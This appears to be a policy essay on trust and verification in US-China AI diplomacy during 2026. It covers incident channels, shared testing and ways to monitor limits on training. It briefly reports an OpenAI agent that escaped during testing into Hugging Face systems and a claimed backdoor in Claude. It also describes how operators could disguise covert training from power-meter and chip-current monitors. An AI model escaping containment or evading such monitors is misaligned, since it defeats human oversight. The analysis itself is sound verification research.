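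Trade explains much of the warmth between Trump and Xi. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that Xi spoke of stability in May to extend the trade truce and put off new tariffs and export controls while China's economy was struggling. Trump wanted aircraft orders and farm sales, and needed them more after his party lost the midterm elections in November. Each leader therefore had good reason to flatter the other, whatever he felt. The AI dialogue may have been a by-product, since it was an easy way to show that the relationship was producing results.

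Each side has also interpreted the other's interest in talks as a sign of weakness, which resembles Holsti's bad faith model. Bessent told CNBC that the talks would happen because China was "substantially behind". According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing its lead. The leaders' nine hours of cordial conversation had evidently not changed how people around them talked about the other country.

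Wheeler's bonded trust would require the leaders to stop hedging against each other, and there are no signs that they have. The chip controls are a form of hedging, though they don't show that either side broke its word. Trump had not promised to relax them, and Biden tightened his own controls around both of his AI agreements with Xi. The hedging does not seem to come only from officials, because Bessent credited Trump himself with a "very firm line" on chips and said that officials were following his instructions. Bessent also thought that Chinese firms were ordering few H200s because China was trying to develop its own chips. If he was right, China was hedging too.

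Trump and Xi's relationship looks at most like calculative trust, in which each side still weighs the risk of betrayal. Bessent seemed to be weighing that risk when he said he was approaching the Miami meeting with "a very realistic point of view" and described keeping American companies ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Trump's liking for Xi probably made frequent summits easier to arrange, and it gave American officials political cover for agreements that he might otherwise have attacked as weak. Biden and Xi met in person three times in four years, while Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 alone. Each summit gave officials a deadline, and the September agreement came within a week of the first official talks on AI under Trump. This narrower case for the friendship is more convincing because it does not depend on Trump having learned anything about Xi's intentions.

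There is little sign that Xi persuaded Trump of the danger. When they agreed on the incident channel in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. In Shenzhen, he was still arguing against regulation.

Respect may have mattered more to China than friendship. The White House's account of the May summit described a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity". In September, Xinhua reported that the leaders had agreed on "respect, fairness and reciprocity" (*China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026)). American officials have been slower to use the word "respect". The White House titled its September fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and in November Bessent spoke of "balance and reciprocity". Wolf's theory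 of respect would predict that Beijing cares about the word for its own sake as well as for any advantage it brings. But it is hard to show that respect produced the AI agreement, because China had also wanted AI talks with Biden, who called its leader a dictator.

Biden and Trump have achieved similar results with Xi, judging by what both governments have put in writing. Biden and Xi produced one round of talks and one sentence on nuclear weapons, while Trump and Xi have produced a new dialogue and a channel that neither side has yet defined in public. The channel could be more useful than the Lima statement, and the reported understanding on military decisions would be a larger achievement than either if China confirmed it. Even then, the greater danger in 2026 would explain the difference in results at least as well as the greater warmth between Trump and Xi.

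### Bessent and He

Bessent and He Lifeng have negotiated with each other much more than the presidents have. In 2025 they led five rounds of trade talks, in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur, and the last round prepared the truce that Trump and Xi endorsed in Busan. When Bessent wanted an incident channel, he could raise it with someone whose earlier promises he had been able to check. Their relationship resembles the repeated game that Axelrod described and the working relationship between Shultz and Shevardnadze.

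The two men's opinions of each other are not documented. Official accounts call their meetings "candid" and "constructive", but diplomats use those words for most meetings. The results could come from interests, pressure from their leaders or familiarity with the subject rather than personal trust.

Giving them responsibility for AI puts the talks in the hands of two people with direct access to their leaders, which the negotiators at Geneva in 2024 lacked. But they also bargain over tariffs and export controls, so a trade dispute could delay talks on AI, or one side could offer cooperation on AI in exchange for chips. Singer argues that Washington should refuse any such exchange, as it did in 2024.

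### What only private records could settle

Chinese notes of the Shenzhen meeting would show whether Xi accepted Bessent's formula on military decisions or merely repeated that humans should control AI. He Lifeng's instructions for New York would show whether Beijing wanted the incident channel for its own sake or offered it to improve the mood of the trade talks. Historians learned what Gorbachev thought of Reagan partly from Gorbachev's remarks to the Politburo. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows what Xi tells his colleagues about Trump, and Xi has strong reasons to keep it secret while the trade talks continue.

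American records could show whether Trump's view of Xi ever changed a decision on AI. The best evidence would be a case in which Trump overruled his advisers because he believed something Xi had told him. The public record contains no such case. It includes decisions that the friendship did not prevent, but private papers might reveal that Trump rejected tougher measures for Xi's sake.

China suspended its climate talks with the United States over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, and Xi warned Trump about the island again in Shenzhen. If officials still answer the AI channel during another dispute over Taiwan, that would be useful evidence, even without archives, that the channel has outlasted the goodwill that surrounded its creation.

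## What an AI agreement would need trust for

A government needs trust only for the parts of an agreement that it can't check itself. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states' ability to reach any agreement on AI may depend on verification. How much a government could check depends on what the agreement covers.

| Agreement | What the other side could check | What it would have to believe |
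|---|---|---|
| Alerts about serious incidents | Whether anyone answers, and later some of the facts | That its rival will report its own failures and be honest about their cause |
| Shared testing methods | Whether a method works on its own models | That its rival tests the models it really uses |
| Human control of military decisions | Very little | That its rival wants human control for its own reasons, even in a war |
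| Limits on training or deploying models | Much of what happens in known data centres, once the technology is ready | That its rival has no large hidden data centres |

### Alerts about serious incidents

An alert is most valuable when one side might mistake an accident for an attack. In 2024, Lawfare described a scenario in which an American autonomous weapon malfunctions in the South China Sea and Washington wants to tell the Chinese military that the weapon's actions are unintended. Xiao warns that governments that distrust each other may have too little time and information to distinguish a technical failure from a deliberate attack.

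An attacker would also call its attack an accident, so the message alone is weak evidence. Adding technical details that help the other side stop the system makes the message more credible, because an attacker would be reluctant to share them. But the details may also expose a weakness, so the sender has to trust the recipient not to exploit it.

Silence is harder to interpret than an alert, because a government that hears nothing can't tell whether nothing has happened or its rival is hiding something. It can compare the alerts it does receive with its own intelligence, and a rival that reported a failure nobody else had noticed would earn some trust. Building trust this way takes time, and officials who stay in their posts are best placed to keep track of the rival's record of reporting.

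Even an honest government may not know what has gone wrong. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies and universities understand advanced AI best, but governments handle crises. She gives the example of an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during testing into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped contain it. In such a case, a president can't warn his counterpart until a company has told his own officials.

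A crisis line also depends on the other side answering. The former American diplomat Jay Kimmel, writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026, recalls that during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023 the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a telephone link set up for crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a dedicated line because the existing ones fall short in speed, expertise, procedures and resilience, though better equipment would not have helped in 2023 if China did not want to talk.

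### Shared testing methods

Exchanging methods takes little trust. If Chinese experts explain how they organise a "red team", a group that tries to make a model misbehave, American experts can try the approach on their own models and drop it if it doesn't work. The main risk, which Singer raised, is that some methods are dangerous to share.

A government needs much more trust if it relies on its rival's test results. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that the testers must have the right model, that the test must not leak either side's secrets, and that it must measure what it is supposed to. Some chips have a secure area that could help with the first two problems by running only code that both sides had approved and confirming that the tested model was the one in use. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing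 chips could withstand tampering by a well-resourced state. An accurate result can also go out of date. Singer notes that developers update their models after release and that users discover new abilities in them.

Chinese developers publish most of their models for anyone to download, so outsiders can test them without Beijing's cooperation. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which one such model, Kimi K2.5, was less reliable than American models at refusing requests to make biological weapons. Publishing the models also lets anyone who downloads them remove their safeguards.

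### Human control of military decisions

A drone that waits for human approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) include limits on military models among the rules that states might want to verify. But their methods cover only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months, and they acknowledge that much smaller systems may be enough for narrow military tasks. Even inspectors with full access to a command system in peacetime could not tell whether a government would remove the requirement for human approval if it were losing a war.

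Neither side needs much trust if both want human control anyway, as MacCarthy and Schonander think was true of the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, calls nuclear weapons "likely a class of one" because he thinks there is no other military capability for which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. If he is right, the broader understanding that Bessent reported after Shenzhen would require far more trust than the Lima statement did. Each side would be tempted to cheat, because a weapon that has to wait for a human may lose to one that doesn't.

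The wording of an agreement could also cause trouble. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua researcher quoted by AI Safety in China, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the United States and China to agree on red lines instead. They would have to define what counts as crossing one. Kimmel cites a 2015 agreement in which both countries renounced stealing trade secrets with the intent of helping their own companies. It soon failed, he writes, because neither trusted the other to judge intent. Whether a human was "involved" in a decision could be just as hard to settle.

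### Limits on training or deploying models

A government has the most to lose from misplaced trust when it agrees to limit its own companies, because it may fall behind if its rival does not do the same. Researchers have also done the most work on how to verify this kind of agreement.

Proposals for verifying an AI agreement usually start with chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of them running for months. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors with access to data centres could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Because hidden data centres may be difficult to find, they would also track chips from the factory. A determined cheat might spread a training run over many small sites, so inspectors might have to monitor those as well.

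Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to do this: security features built into chips, taps on the cables between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect that a determined state could get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress. The other three could be ready sooner, but interviews work only if inspectors can tell when employees are lying, and the experiments on lie detection give little reason to expect that they can.

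Power meters are attractive because inspectors can keep them out of the operator's control. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a method for finding this rhythm in simulated data. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small-scale tests, the disguise also increased the computation needed for training by 93% to 267%.

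Inspectors would find it harder to tell from power use how much computation took place, because the energy needed for one calculation depends on things the operator controls, such as the chip's voltage and the format of the numbers. Suppose an operator declares 100 units of work, and an honest operator might use anywhere from 1.0 to 1.3 units of energy on each. Inspectors would have to accept any total up to 130 units of energy. An operator who did the declared work with 100 would have 30 left, enough for 50 hidden units of work if each needed only 0.6.

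*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements on real chips showing that an operator could hide work equal to at least 41% of the machine's declared capacity. The limit fell to about 6% in the most restricted case, in which inspectors could rerun the declared work themselves.

A sensor on each chip can reveal more. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current that one chip drew during permitted work and then flagged anything that looked different. The system caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within that work, typically after three seconds. However, mixing about 90 seconds of training into 28 minutes of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold hid one kind of training completely. Inspectors would therefore have to be present when the recordings are made. Similarly, nuclear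 inspectors who compare a warhead with a reference warhead must first know that the reference is genuine.

An alarm from Kimpson's system shows only that a chip did something its operator had not declared, which could be an honest mistake. The system raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate a reliable rate, but if 100,000 chips behaved the same way, they would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A real system would have to combine its sensors to reduce false alarms, and inspectors would still need operators to explain the rest. Inspectors and operators who had worked together for years could probably settle these cases faster, with less risk of a minor fault becoming a diplomatic dispute.

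Neither country would let the other read its companies' data. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that records a digital fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a data centre. Inspectors would later choose some of the records at random and have a secure facility check them. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks would catch at least one false record with a probability of

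1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96%

Each side could observe the parts of the device it didn't trust, so the sides would not need to agree on a trustworthy chip. But the device is still only a design. It would make the results of secret work harder to send out over the cables, but it would not prevent the work itself.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)*, a draft treaty, would restrict the connections between chips so that they could run existing models but not train large new ones. This approach depends less on interpreting sensors, but it would not stop anyone from using a dangerous model that already existed.

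### How far the nuclear comparison holds

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* objects that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage", the measure used to limit battleships in the 1920s. This is true of models, but inspectors could count chips much as they once counted missiles. Verifying that a model has been destroyed is harder. American and Soviet inspectors could watch missiles being cut up or blown up, but nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy of a file. Because models can be copied, inspection leaves gaps that increase the need for trust. Copying also makes misplaced trust harder to undo, and it doesn't help leaders judge whom to trust.

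Reagan and Gorbachev bargained over weapons their governments owned. Private companies develop most advanced AI, so a promise between presidents means little unless each president can control the companies in their own country. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that governments may refuse to impose rules on their companies until they can see their rivals doing the same.

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the American government restricted foreign access to it, and the company withdrew it from public use. A government could not have cut off access to a model people had already downloaded. Friendship between presidents is therefore less useful for AI than it was for missiles. Ties between the scientists and officials who test models matter more, because those people are likely to learn of a problem first.

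Missiles took years to develop, but McGuire writes that AI models double in capability every four months. At that rate, they became about nine times as capable between Trump and Xi's meetings in Busan and Shenzhen. An AI agreement would therefore need frequent revision, which is easier for negotiators who already know each other. But a rival's good behaviour over one generation of models is weaker evidence about how it will behave over the next, because the rival may gain more by cheating with a more capable model.

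The two governments also disagree about the danger. McGuire argues that American and Soviet nuclear talks achieved nothing substantive until the Cuban missile crisis frightened both sides, and that Chinese leaders have never had such a scare. He slightly overstates this, since both superpowers signed the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions on that continent. The problem isn't only on the Chinese side either, since Trump has often dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity. Like the players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, governments that don't know where the danger begins have less reason to hold back, even if they trust each other.

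Personal trust could help with this disagreement. A leader may dismiss a rival's warning as an attempt to slow his country down, and Kimmel thinks Beijing may see proposals for a joint pause that way. The leader might take the same warning more seriously from someone he trusted, and he would have even better reason to believe a test that his own scientists could repeat.

### Talk, pressure or both

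Xiao argues that practical safety work is possible despite mutual distrust. She would start with misuse by terrorists and criminals, where the two governments' interests are closest, and have a technical group meet regularly to discuss failures of advanced models. She also suggests easier subjects, such as protecting children. The strongest objection is that distrust already affects the technical work. Xiao reports that a Chinese government database identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. Each side could see the other's safety warnings as attacks on its companies. Xiao accepts that official talks need "a minimum level of mutual confidence", and asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before they meet. The Shenzhen summit went ahead three days after Washington restricted chips,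 so talks can continue after such a step, though the restrictions may have made them less productive.

MacCarthy and Schonander want regular exchanges between government experts, with no bargaining. Red lines could come later, once these exchanges had restored some trust. They adopt what Sheehan (2026) calls "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Under this approach, each country acts for its own reasons and tells the other what it has learned.

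The weakness of this plan, as Kydd's model suggests, is that harmless exchanges reveal little about whether a rival would keep a promise that required a sacrifice. Years of good meetings could therefore give both sides a shared vocabulary and useful contacts without showing that either would accept a limit on training. MacCarthy and Schonander could correctly answer that parallel action doesn't depend on such promises, but this limits their approach to measures that each country would take alone.

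Kimmel's small survey suggests that experienced officials expect less from official talks than participants in unofficial ones do. He asked seven former American officials and six people involved in unofficial, or Track 2, talks to rate the chances of progress on twelve topics. The officials gave only two a better than even chance: nuclear risk, and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more hopeful about nearly everything. Kimmel found the respondents mainly through his own contacts, so the survey can't show which group is right.

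Singer's narrow approach rules out trading chips for Chinese safety promises. In such a trade, China could break its promises and still keep the chips. But if Beijing wants chips most, refusing to discuss them removes the strongest incentive Washington could offer. Baker and colleagues suggest that if inspectors could verify how buyers used exported chips, the United States might be able to sell more of them without giving up its security aims. Until inspectors can do that, Singer's caution seems justified.

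Others think that dialogue can help a rival. McGuire believes that Beijing uses safety talks to seek American technology, would not keep an agreement that constrained it, and could break one without being caught. He would allow narrow talks but tighten export controls until the American lead grew from about eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He argues that China would then have a reason to accept limits on both countries. The R Street Institute supports talking but opposes signing anything, because formal limits constrain only the countries that comply. It points to Japan's departure from the naval treaties in the 1930s and the secret Soviet biological weapons programme.

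These critics have a good case against signing limits on training now, since nobody has yet tested the monitoring technology at full scale. Their case against more modest agreements is weaker. Kimmel replies that export controls can stay in the existing economic talks, which leaves plenty of risks that both countries want to reduce. R Street Institute's examples are as relevant to how to design a treaty as to whether to sign one. Japan gave two years' notice before it left the naval treaty, while the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections that might have exposed Soviet cheating.

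McGuire's strategy has a further difficulty. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues in AI Safety in China's newsletter that the harder each country seeks security through a technological lead, the less secure both may become. Pressure might push China to accept limits, as the Pershing missiles helped push the Soviet Union to do. But if China accepted an agreement only because it was behind, the agreement would be in danger as soon as China caught up.
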